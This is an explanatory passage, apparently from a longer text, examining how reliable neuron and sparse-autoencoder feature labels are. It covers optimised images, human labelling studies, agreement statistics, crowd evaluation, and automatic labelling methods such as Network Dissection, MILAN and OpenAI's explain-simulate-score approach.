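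Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the weakly activating photographs but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the neuron. If people needed to understand the neuron to do the task, their accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

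The new baselines change how the networks compare. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 above its own, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. Scores of around 80 per cent are also less impressive if people could reach 60 per cent by elimination.

The comparison between optimised images and photographs is more reliable. Borowski and colleagues' control condition could not reveal the problem, because it removed the weakly activating images together with the strong ones. But they also ran versions with only strongly activating images, where participants could not answer by elimination, and people still did better with photographs. The score of about 65 per cent with a single optimised image comes from one of these versions, so optimised images do give people some information.

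Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice with two new tasks. In one, participants clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. The quality checks were passed by 377 participants.

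The researchers scored each click from 0 to 100, with 50 for a spot of average activation. The median was 86 for an ordinary classifier, ViT-B, and between 71 and about 80 for four more general models of similar size, including CLIP. People could evidently learn where these features were active, and cleaner features may be part of the reason. But the study cannot show what the MACO picture contributed, because everyone saw it together with the photographs and heatmaps.

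### Do the pictures take the same route through the network?

Experiments with viewers do not reveal why optimised images help so little, so in *Don't trust your eyes* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024), Robert Geirhos and colleagues looked inside the network. They also showed that someone with access to a model can make its visualisations misleading, but their main experiment used a network that nobody had tampered with.

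They reasoned that a good picture for the class "cat" should activate roughly the same neurons on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They chose output neurons of InceptionV1 because their correct labels are known. For each layer, they compared the activations produced by two images using a rank correlation, which is high if the neurons that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They made three comparisons:

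- between photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- between photographs of a class and the optimised image for that class.

They then rescaled the result:

score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_same, s_different and s_picture are the average correlations in the three comparisons. A score of 1 means that the network processes the picture as it would a photograph of the same class. A score of 0 means that the picture is no more similar to photographs of that class than an unrelated photograph would be. With invented numbers, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.3, and a cat photograph and the cat picture at 0.32, the score is 0.02 / 0.2, or 0.1.

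The actual scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from a photograph in low-level details such as edges. But the mismatch extended well beyond these details, into middle layers where the researchers would expect an optimised image of a cat and a photograph of a cat to share features. They conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

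The conclusion is somewhat broader than the check, which covers the output neurons of one network and one method of making pictures. The check may also score optimised images too low. Two photographs of aeroplanes can resemble each other partly because both contain sky, and a picture that isolated the aeroplane would lose that part of the similarity. Missing backgrounds might explain a score somewhat below 1, but they are a less convincing explanation for a score near 0 across most of the network. Passing the check would not prove a method reliable, because two images can produce similar activations in a layer in different ways.

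### What can a maximum reveal?

Better optimisation would not remove the problem entirely. *Don't trust your eyes* also contains theorems about what a viewer could learn from a perfect search. The viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values, and may use any rule to predict the activation for every other image.

If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, a viewer who predicts 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5. The first theorem states that, for neural networks in general, no prediction rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. Whatever the rule, for any neuron there is another possible neuron with the same two images and the same two activations for which the rule's maximum error is at least 0.5.

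Two neurons that each take a single pixel as input show why. The pixel's brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first neuron's activation rises slowly from 0 to 0.1 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.9, then steeply to 1. The second's rises steeply to 0.9 by brightness 0.1, then slowly to 1. For both neurons, black gives the lowest activation, 0, and white gives the highest, 1, so the viewer cannot tell them apart. But for a mid-grey pixel, the first neuron gives about 0.06 and the second about 0.94. A prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.44 for both, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. Sharper bends in the two curves can bring this error as close to 0.5 as one likes.

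The two neurons also illustrate the second theorem, which concerns the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The correct answer for the mid-grey pixel differs between the two neurons, so no rule based on the two extreme images can be right for both.

Knowing that a neuron always responds more to a brighter pixel, or that the graph of its response is made of straight pieces, is not enough to predict its other responses from its extremes, because both example neurons have these properties. With two pixels, the extremes are not enough even if the neuron is known to compute a simple weighted sum. Suppose one neuron has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, another has 0.1 and 0.9, and each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. Both neurons give their maximum of 1 for two white pixels and their minimum of 0 for two black pixels, but if only the first pixel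 is white, the first neuron gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

This two-pixel result depends on how the search limits the image. If the search fixed the overall length of the input, as in the earlier two-pixel example, the best image would reveal the ratio of the weights. But each real pixel has its own upper and lower limits, and neurons deep in a network are not simple weighted sums.

The theorems allow some exceptions. The extreme images are enough if the activation is constant or a straight-line function of a single input. They are also enough to tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range if the viewer knows that it changes only slowly between similar images.

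None of this contradicts the 82 per cent in the first experiment. The theorems concern what can be guaranteed for any mathematically possible neuron, including many that training might never produce. The participants judged neurons in a trained network, used what they knew about the visual world, and chose between photographs from opposite extremes. The theorems also do not count against photographs that show weak and moderate responses, because these give information that the maximum leaves out. But strongly activating photographs have much the same weakness as optimised images, because they show only one end of the range. That agrees with the sharp fall in accuracy when participants had to judge slightly less extreme photographs.

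### What the pictures may still be good for

Optimised images helped people more than having no aid in both kinds of test, but photographs did as well or better each time and are easier to produce. The experiments leave little reason to rely on optimised images for predicting which photographs activate a neuron, at least for the methods tested.

A better defence is that the pictures are for forming hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not confirmation, and advise researchers to combine them with other methods, including dataset examples. The revised "dog head" label in the 2017 article is an example of pictures improving a hypothesis. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task measures only one kind of usefulness, and that pictures might still help in other ways, such as comparing networks.

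The experiments neither support nor refute this defence. To test it, researchers would have to ask one group to write hypotheses from optimised images and another to write them from photographs, then check both sets against new images. If the defence is right and a picture only suggests a hypothesis, a label based on the picture alone is still a guess, even in a published catalogue.

Newer methods may do better. Görgün and colleagues report, based partly on a user study, that VITAL's pictures were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. But a sense of understanding can be misleading. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, yet their clicks were least accurate for that model.

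The averages also hide large differences between neurons. In the test with covered patches, participants scored close to chance or slightly above it on most neurons, clearly below chance on one, and very well on a few, including one that apparently responded to a yellow-and-black pattern. The pictures therefore do help with some neurons, and a researcher who presents a few clear cases may be right about each of them.

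It is hard to predict which neurons these are. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that a neuron's layer was a poor guide in most networks. Neurons that responded to a small area of the image or to few images were not reliably easier to interpret either. Neurons that people understood well in the easy task were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder one. Colin and colleagues did find that models whose features respond to small areas were easier to interpret, but they compared averages for only six models and used autoencoder features instead of neurons. The surest way to check an individual neuron's label is still to test it on new photographs, including some that activate the neuron only moderately.

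## How far do labels depend on the person who gives them?

Agreement between labellers shows how much a neuron's label depends on who wrote it, but testing whether the label predicts the neuron's activations requires new examples. Two labellers may both write "dog head" after looking at the same nine photographs, and both be wrong. Two others may write "dog fur" and "brown texture" for the same neuron, and both labels may predict its activations equally well on new photographs.

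### How much agreement is due to chance?

Suppose two labellers each sort the same 100 neurons into interpretable and not interpretable. Each calls 60 interpretable, and they agree on 70 of the 100.

| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: not interpretable | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Agreement on 70 per cent sounds reasonable, but two people who said "interpretable" at random 60 per cent of the time would also agree often. Both would say yes to 36 per cent of the neurons (0.6 × 0.6) and no to 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52 per cent. Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Zimmermann and colleagues used in their test with covered patches, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

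κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

Both labellers judge 60 per cent of the neurons to be interpretable, but each rejects a quarter of the neurons that the other accepts. Matching totals can therefore hide a good deal of disagreement about individual neurons.

The same raw agreement is stronger evidence when raters are less likely to agree by chance. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently judged the same features. They agreed 70.0 per cent of the time when choosing between named categories of relation, with a kappa of 0.576. That implies a chance agreement of about 29 per cent, compared with 52 per cent in the invented example. They agreed more closely when rating how plausible an interpretation was, with ratings within one point of each other for 92.5 per cent of the features. A version of kappa that gives partial credit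 for near misses was 0.841. This is good agreement, although both raters came from the same specialism and may have shared its habits.

### What the count of 50 CLIP neurons can show

Claims about how interpretable a network is often rest on a count like the one above. The 76 per cent figure for CLIP comes from a sample of 50 neurons in the last convolutional layer of its image side. Goh and colleagues classed 38 of them as interpretable, 9 (18 per cent) as polysemantic and 3 (6 per cent) as uninterpretable. They gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88 per cent for the interpretable share.

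The usual formula reproduces that interval:

0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.76 ± 0.12

The interval is calculated only from the share and the number of neurons, so it covers only sampling error, the chance that these 50 neurons were unusually clear or unusually obscure. It assumes that the same people, with the same standards, would judge all the other neurons in the layer. If they had found the same share among 5,000 neurons, the interval would have narrowed to about 75 to 77 per cent, but a stricter labeller who accepted only 60 per cent of those neurons would still disagree with them just as much.

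The share of neurons counted as interpretable also depends on the definition. Goh and colleagues wrote that the polysemantic neurons had interpretable facets, so someone could fairly count them as interpretable. The share would then rise by 18 points to 94 per cent, which is more than the sampling error of 12 points either way.

Researchers still count interpretable neurons by hand in small samples. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that all 20 neurons in a random sample from a language model each responded to a specific concept that a person could understand, such as planning verbs or loud sounds. But even if only 90 per cent of the model's neurons did so, all 20 neurons in a random sample would do so about one time in eight. A second labeller might also disagree about some of the 20.

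### What the strongest examples hide

Labellers who agree may share a mistake, especially when they all look only at the strongest examples. Suppose a collection of photographs includes 1,000 of dogs, and a neuron responds only to the 50 in which the dog's eyes are closed. A labeller looks at the top nine photographs, doesn't notice the eyes and writes "dog". A second labeller checks the label against the same nine photographs and confirms it.

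Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that the usual crowd study has the same weakness. Participants see the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge how well a label matches them. This measures only recall, the share of activating images that the label fits. In the example, recall is perfect because all 50 activating photographs show dogs. But precision, the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron, is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent.

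Labellers can just as easily choose a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs but most strongly to sleeping ones, a labeller may write "sleeping dog". This label fits the top nine photographs but misses most of what activates the neuron. Those photographs alone cannot show whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation between the label and the activation over the whole collection:

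ρ = average of (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation for image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the image contains what the label describes and 0 if it doesn't. The μs are the averages of the two quantities, and the σs are their standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means the label predicts the activations perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them. If the neuron with the closed-eyed dogs is either on or off, the label "dog" has a correlation of 0.21.

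Strongly activating examples are a better guide to some features than to others. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) sorts autoencoder features into five groups by their accuracy on an interpretability test. In the best group, accuracy stayed high from the strongest examples to the weakest, while in the other groups it fell more sharply. A labeller who sees only the strongest examples cannot tell which kind of feature they are labelling.

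### The same neuron in different collections

The choice of text collection can mislead labellers too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, may appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. They found the same illusion for combinations of neurons, so labelling directions instead of single neurons does not by itself remove it. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the collections of text, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

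The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest different patterns in different collections. Two careful labellers might therefore disagree because they used different collections, even if neither misread the examples. Labellers who used the same collection might agree perfectly on a label that fails elsewhere, and kappa would not reveal this because it measures only their agreement.

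*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons associated with predicting one particular next word or word fragment, which are more likely to behave consistently. It also uses The Pile, a large collection assembled from many smaller ones, and each set of top examples came from at least two of these. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. The variety of sources addresses the worry about narrow collections, but the worry about extreme examples remains because the paper leaves weaker activations for future work.

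### Asking a crowd

Measuring correlation over a whole collection requires someone to judge whether each image contains what the label describes. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the version of Oikarinen and colleagues' work published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, puts the cost at about $600 for one label and 50,000 images. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk using images whose correct labels were known, raters gave wrong answers about 23 per cent of the time.

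An error rate of that size makes the measurement unreliable for rare concepts. If 10 out of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a typical rater will correctly mark about 8 of them and wrongly mark about 228 of the other 990, so about 97 per cent of the marks will be wrong.

A majority vote helps less than one might expect, because it ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead, and in one version they assume that a concept is present in 5 per cent of images. If two of three raters see a lizard and the error rate is 23 per cent, the probability that the image contains one is only about 15 per cent, whereas a majority vote would count it as present. If all three see it, the probability is about 66 per cent. Another version replaces the fixed 5 per cent with a separate estimate for each image from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

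They also had to decide which images to show. A small random sample may contain no lizards, and showing only the strongest examples brings back the problem of recall. They used SigLIP to guess which images contained the concept, and mostly drew those that were likely to matter for the correlation. They then corrected for the uneven sampling by weighting each image, so that one with ten times the usual chance of being drawn counts for a tenth as much. Together the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

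The main study covered 100 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Programs wrote the labels using five methods, and people judged only whether each image contained what a label described. Three raters looked at each of 180 images per neuron. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the activations. The researchers think this method probably did best because it was the only one designed to explain the full range of activations. Two methods that used language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they relied on the strongest examples and wrote labels that were too specific.

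The figure of 0.2 is somewhat uncertain because it includes SigLIP's estimates. With a plain majority vote, the best method's labels scored about 0.12 in both networks, although the ranking of the methods changed little. A well-chosen label can still have a low correlation, because no short label can fit a polysemantic neuron well and a yes-or-no concept cannot match every change in an activation.

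The raters often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, a statistic like Cohen's for more than two raters, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the vision transformer. In the earlier trial it was about 0.40 for the crowd but 0.77 for three of the researchers, who judged images for the same ten neurons. Much of the crowd's disagreement therefore seems to come from inattention or lack of knowledge, which better raters can reduce. But the trial used concepts chosen for their clarity, so careful people might agree less about harder ones. Some labels in the main study were also hard for anyone to apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which one of the programs sometimes wrote.

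Experts can do much better under easier conditions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read machine-written descriptions of neurons and judged whether each neuron would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers and were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the researchers had drawn the 30 neurons from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result shows how well labels can work for the clearest neurons.

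Half of those passages activated the neuron, and a balanced test like this can make a label look better than it is. Suppose someone tests the label "dog" from the earlier example on 15 photographs of dogs with closed eyes and 15 random photographs that don't activate the neuron. Only one or two of the random photographs will show a dog, so the label will be right about 95 per cent of the time, even though its correlation over the whole collection is only 0.21. The expert study's 0.81 and the crowd study's 0.2 therefore can't be compared directly, even setting aside how the studies chose their neurons.

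### One label for a hundred features

People can easily agree on a broad label, but broader labels give less information about any one feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that an expert had labelled by hand in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers. McCann calls this "descriptive collision", the reverse of polysemanticity.

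He also measured how much the labels narrow down the choice of feature. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, or nine or ten yes-or-no questions. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits missing. Someone who has read a label is therefore still, in effect, choosing between about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

The labels averaged three words, which leaves little room for detail. The expert added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of these notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except". Features labelled "plural nouns" had notes about algebra, scientific texts or several languages, and one note ended "not sure if spurious". The expert evidently knew that the short label left something out, and a catalogue that keeps only the labels omits those reservations.

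The numbers would probably be different for a random sample of features. The fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural or the gender of words, so the collection concentrates on a small part of grammar, where overlap is likely. However, McCann counted only identical labels, so he treated "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as different, although they mean almost the same thing.

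Different features can correctly share a label. A model may represent plural nouns in several layers, and McCann accepts that the same label can then be right for each representation. But it is misleading to write that a model "uses the plural-noun feature", as if there were only one.

### When the label fits but the feature stays silent

A labeller can also describe the examples correctly and still be wrong about new ones, because the feature itself is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating texts and had it write ten similar ones, then measured sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the feature. The procedure doesn't use labels, so a badly worded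 label cannot lower the result.

Of 1,347 features with high scores on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6 per cent) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (about 2 per cent) on a fifth or fewer. The researchers had to drop nearly four fifths of their original 10,000 features, mostly because the features activated too rarely or stopped activating when the text was shortened. The rates may be different for those features.

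To check whether the language model had simply written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people a feature's activating texts and one further text, and asked how well the further text fitted. The raters did not know whether it was a real example, a text written for another feature or a text that had failed to activate this one. They called 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83 per cent of the real ones.

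One known cause of wrong labels is feature absorption. An autoencoder may have a feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra. Training rewards it for using few features at a time, so the mathematics feature may be inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. A labeller who sees the mathematics feature's texts about geometry and statistics will reasonably write "mathematics", since nothing in those texts shows that algebra is missing. A different labeller would probably have made the same mistake, because it comes from how the autoencoder divides up the subject and not from labeller bias.

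### Seeing other people's answers

Kappa is informative only if the labellers worked independently, and a public website can make that difficult. Neuronpedia, now a research tool for sparse autoencoders, began as a game in which volunteers explained neurons in a language model. Players saw existing explanations and could vote for one or write their own. Several early players worried that seeing these explanations would bias them, and one avoided looking at the suggested explanation until he had formed an opinion.

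The site's creator agreed that there was some risk, but he showed players the explanations so that near-duplicates wouldn't split the vote. If the explanations were hidden, four votes for "cherry" would beat three for "banana" and three for "bananas", although six of the ten players had the same idea. He thought hiding the explanations by default was worth considering, and suggested that software could merge entries that mean the same thing.

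Players also asked for a way to say that no explanation fitted or that a neuron was a "polysemantic mess". Without one, the game pushes people towards finding a meaning. One player first wondered whether the words on his screen had anything in common, then decided that they suggested an approaching resolution between people, and he may have been right. These remarks come from a discussion, not an experiment, so they show that the bias is plausible but not how large it is. But if players do copy one another, the votes will show more agreement than the neuron justifies.

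### Making labels less personal

Blind labelling removes this influence with little extra work. Labellers write down their own answer before they see anyone else's, and they don't know which answer the researchers hope for. The two raters in *From Input to Output* worked this way, without access to each other's labels or to the automatic scores. A site like Neuronpedia could do the same by showing existing explanations only after a player has answered, and merging duplicates later.

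Using several labellers reduces careless errors. If each is wrong 23 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and the majority of nine between 3 and 4 per cent. But the errors are often not independent. Labellers who share a set of examples, a professional training or a political outlook may make the same mistake, and adding more such labellers won't correct it. If researchers publish each person's labels as well as the majority label, readers can see where the labellers disagreed.

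Only examples that played no part in choosing the label can expose a shared mistake. They should come from more than one collection, as the BERT study suggests, and include moderate and weak activations as well as near misses. Dogs with open eyes would have shown at once that the label "dog" was wrong, but random photographs barely tested it. McCann proposes a similar test for features that share a label. A judge reads the label and has to tell texts that activate one feature from texts that activate only a similar feature. If "plural nouns" described both features equally well, the judge would score about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. McCann has not yet tried the test on a large scale.

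A longer label, such as "plural nouns, mainly in scientific texts", can include qualifications that three words leave out. A label can also be a weighted list, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The best method in the crowd study can produce such lists, but the study tested only its single-concept labels. Weighted lists take more work to read, and anyone checking one has to judge every concept in it. Extra detail can also make a label worse. If the detail comes only from the top nine photographs, the label may describe those nine more closely and the rest of the neuron's responses less well.

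## Does automatic labelling remove human judgement?

A program can write labels without copying other people's answers or losing concentration, but people still choose the words it can use, the examples it receives and the score a label has to reach. The best-known designs are Network Dissection and MILAN, which label neurons in image networks, and a method from OpenAI for language models. None of them needs an optimised picture, so nobody has to choose a regulariser.

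### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017. It starts from a large collection of images in which people have marked what each area shows. Their list has about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, here a whole channel, the program takes four steps:

- It runs every image through the network and records the activation at each position.
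- It finds the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
- It enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the area above that level.
- It compares the marked areas with the areas that people labelled, one concept at a time.

The score for a label is the number of pixels that lie in both areas divided by the number that lie in at least one. Suppose a neuron's areas cover 10,000 pixels, the dogs in the collection cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both. Then 36,000 pixels lie in at least one, and the score for "dog" is 4,000 / 36,000, or 0.11. The neuron gets the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04.

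Nobody has to look at the neuron, and the same images and settings always produce the same label. But the program can only pick from the list. If a neuron responds to fur, and the list contains dogs but not fur, the label may be "dog", just as the activation atlas labelled a diver's air tank "steam locomotive". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods, objects to fixed lists in general because a model may have learned something that nobody thought to include.

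The pass mark of 0.04 is also a human choice, and a lenient one. If a neuron's areas and a concept's areas are the same size, only about 8 per cent of each has to overlap. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the mark alters how many neurons get a label but leaves the ranking of networks much the same. Comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than the number of labelled neurons reported for any one network.

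### Learning from people's descriptions

MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues presented in 2022, can write phrases that are on no list. The researchers first showed people the image regions that activated each of many neurons most strongly, and asked them to describe what the regions had in common. They then trained a model on these descriptions, so that it could describe the regions for a new neuron. From the possible descriptions d, MILAN picks the one that maximises

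log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

Here E stands for the neuron's image regions, p(d | E) is the probability of the description given those regions, and p(d) is its probability for any neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions over phrases that fit almost anything.

In an invented example, "an animal" has a probability of 0.20 given the regions and 0.05 in general, while "a dog's face" has 0.04 and 0.0005. MILAN produces "an animal" if λ is zero and "a dog's face" once λ is above about 0.35. The researchers set λ, so they decide how specific the labels will be. This λ is unrelated to the one that weights the regulariser in feature visualisation.

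MILAN also reflects the vocabulary and habits of the people who wrote the training descriptions. If they usually named objects and ignored textures, it will tend to do the same, even for neurons that no person has examined. Because it works from each neuron's strongest responses, it can make the same mistakes as a person who looks only at the top nine photographs.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

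In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model, GPT-4, to label the neurons of an older one, GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

- Explain: GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation for each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short explanation.
- Simulate: GPT-4 receives the explanation and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation for each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
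- Score: a program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The invented example below compares two labels for the same neuron on one short sentence.

| | In | 2003 | she | sold | 12 | boats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "years" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simulated from "numbers" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 |

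The score is the correlation that Oikarinen and colleagues used for image labels, with predictions from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no. For "years", each value's difference from its row's average is multiplied by the matching difference in the other row, and these products add up to 63.3. The squared differences add up to 51.3 for one row and 83.3 for the other, so the score is 63.3 / √(51.3 × 83.3), or 0.97. A simulation that predicted 5 for "2003" instead of 10 would get the same score, because correlation does not depend on the overall scale.

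OpenAI singled out labels that scored at least 0.8. Both labels in the example reach that mark, although "numbers" wrongly implies that the neuron responds as strongly to 12 as to 2003. In practice, less than 1 per cent of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored this high. Feldhus and Kopf put the number at about 1,000, while Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put it at about 1,700.

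Feldhus and Kopf also point out that a high score is hard to interpret, because it depends on the simulating model as well as the label. A capable model may guess well from a vague label, and a weaker one may fail with a good label.

People also write the prompt, which shapes the labels. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, prints its prompt in full. The prompt requires each label to be one sentence of at most 30 words, to avoid being "overly specific or overly broad", and to cover most or all of the activating words. It also includes sample labels, such as "verbs related to decision-making and preferences", and 15 passages ordered by activation strength. A prompt that allowed 100 words, or gave more abstract samples, would probably produce different labels for the same features.

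### Do high-scoring labels pass stricter tests?

Huang and colleagues found a weakness in how OpenAI chose the text for scoring labels. OpenAI scored each label on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the label fits them. Only a passage containing "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one passage in a hundred contains "2001", five random passages will all lack it about 95 per cent of the time, and the label can then get a perfect score although half of it is wrong.

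They therefore tested labels on text chosen to expose such mistakes. They randomly selected 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron, and checked whether the label covered them.

On average, 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted a label activated the neuron (precision), and the labels covered 50 per cent of the text that activated it (recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Labels paired with random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's labels were informative. But within this group, a higher OpenAI score did not mean a better result on the new test.

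The test is somewhat strict, because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI meant its score to show only that a label explained most of a neuron's strongest activations. Still, a reader who sees a neuron labelled "days of the week" in a catalogue will expect it to respond to Thursday.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons as their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran the second sentence, but gave the chosen neurons the activations they had for the first. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

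They repeated this with groups of neurons and with other tasks, such as naming capitals or changing the tense of verbs. On most tasks, except those with labels about numbers, the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test sentences had a much larger effect, which shows that the experiment could detect an effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that part of the problem is labelling neurons one at a time.

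The wording of the labels also caused difficulties. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". A typical label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves open whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Someone has to decide what such a label means before anyone can test it. Huang and colleagues checked the test sentences by hand and removed the ambiguous ones, so their stricter test also depended on human judgement.

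### Other ways to score a label

Feldhus and Kopf sort the available measures into five families:

- Simulation predicts activations from the label, as OpenAI's method does. Simpler versions predict only whether a passage activates the feature.
- Input tests check whether examples that fit the label activate the feature more than other examples do.
- Output tests change the feature's activation and check whether the model's output changes as the label predicts.
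- Similarity measures compare the wording of a label with that of a label already known to be correct.
- Human ratings cover whether a label is plausible, readable or useful.

The two experiments by Huang and colleagues are an input test and an output test. Feldhus and Kopf consider output tests the most rigorous, but find that most automatic measures show only correlations. They also find that researchers in this field ask people to judge labels less often than researchers in neighbouring fields.

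A label that does well on one measure can do badly on another. *From Input to Output* gives the example of a feature that activates on words about cats but makes the model more likely to write words such as "cute" and "lovely". "Cats" describes the input and "affectionate words" describes the output, so whoever chooses the measure decides which label scores better. The input and output descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of the features that had reliable descriptions of both.

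The program in that paper describes the input, the output and the link between them. The researchers set a pass mark for each. The input description passes if at least 80 per cent of the texts that should activate the feature do so and at least 80 per cent of the near misses do not. The program revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds until they pass. The share of new features that passed every mark rose from 58 to 92 per cent when the program could also use lessons stored from earlier successes. Some of that gain is probably due to better descriptions, but some may come from learning to meet these particular marks.

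### Do people and language models agree?

Jin and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI language model they used as a judge. Three people each assessed 30 autoencoder features. For each feature, they read the same activating passages as the labelling model, wrote their own description and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time, so each person differed from the model on about 12 of 450 passages.

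The paper doesn't correct its figure of 97.3 per cent agreement for chance, but a correction would probably change little. If a third of the passages activated each feature, two judges who guessed at that rate would agree 56 per cent of the time. The reported agreement would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.94.

Agreement was weaker when Jin and colleagues compared interpretability scores for individual features. Scores from people and GPT-5-mini had an average correlation of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. Most features scored high, and each score was based on 15 passages, so one or two answers could easily change a feature's rank.

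The instructions given to people also closely followed the models' prompts, including the 30-word limit and the sample labels. The study therefore shows that GPT-5-mini can substitute for people who follow these instructions on features like these, but not that people would describe the features in the same way without the instructions.

Sorting features into categories produced more disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, which compares language models with brain scans, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had GPT-4 sort features into five groups: meaning, grammar, word form, predictability and "other". Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. The paper reports about 14 per cent disagreement between people and GPT-4, and a kappa of 0.81.

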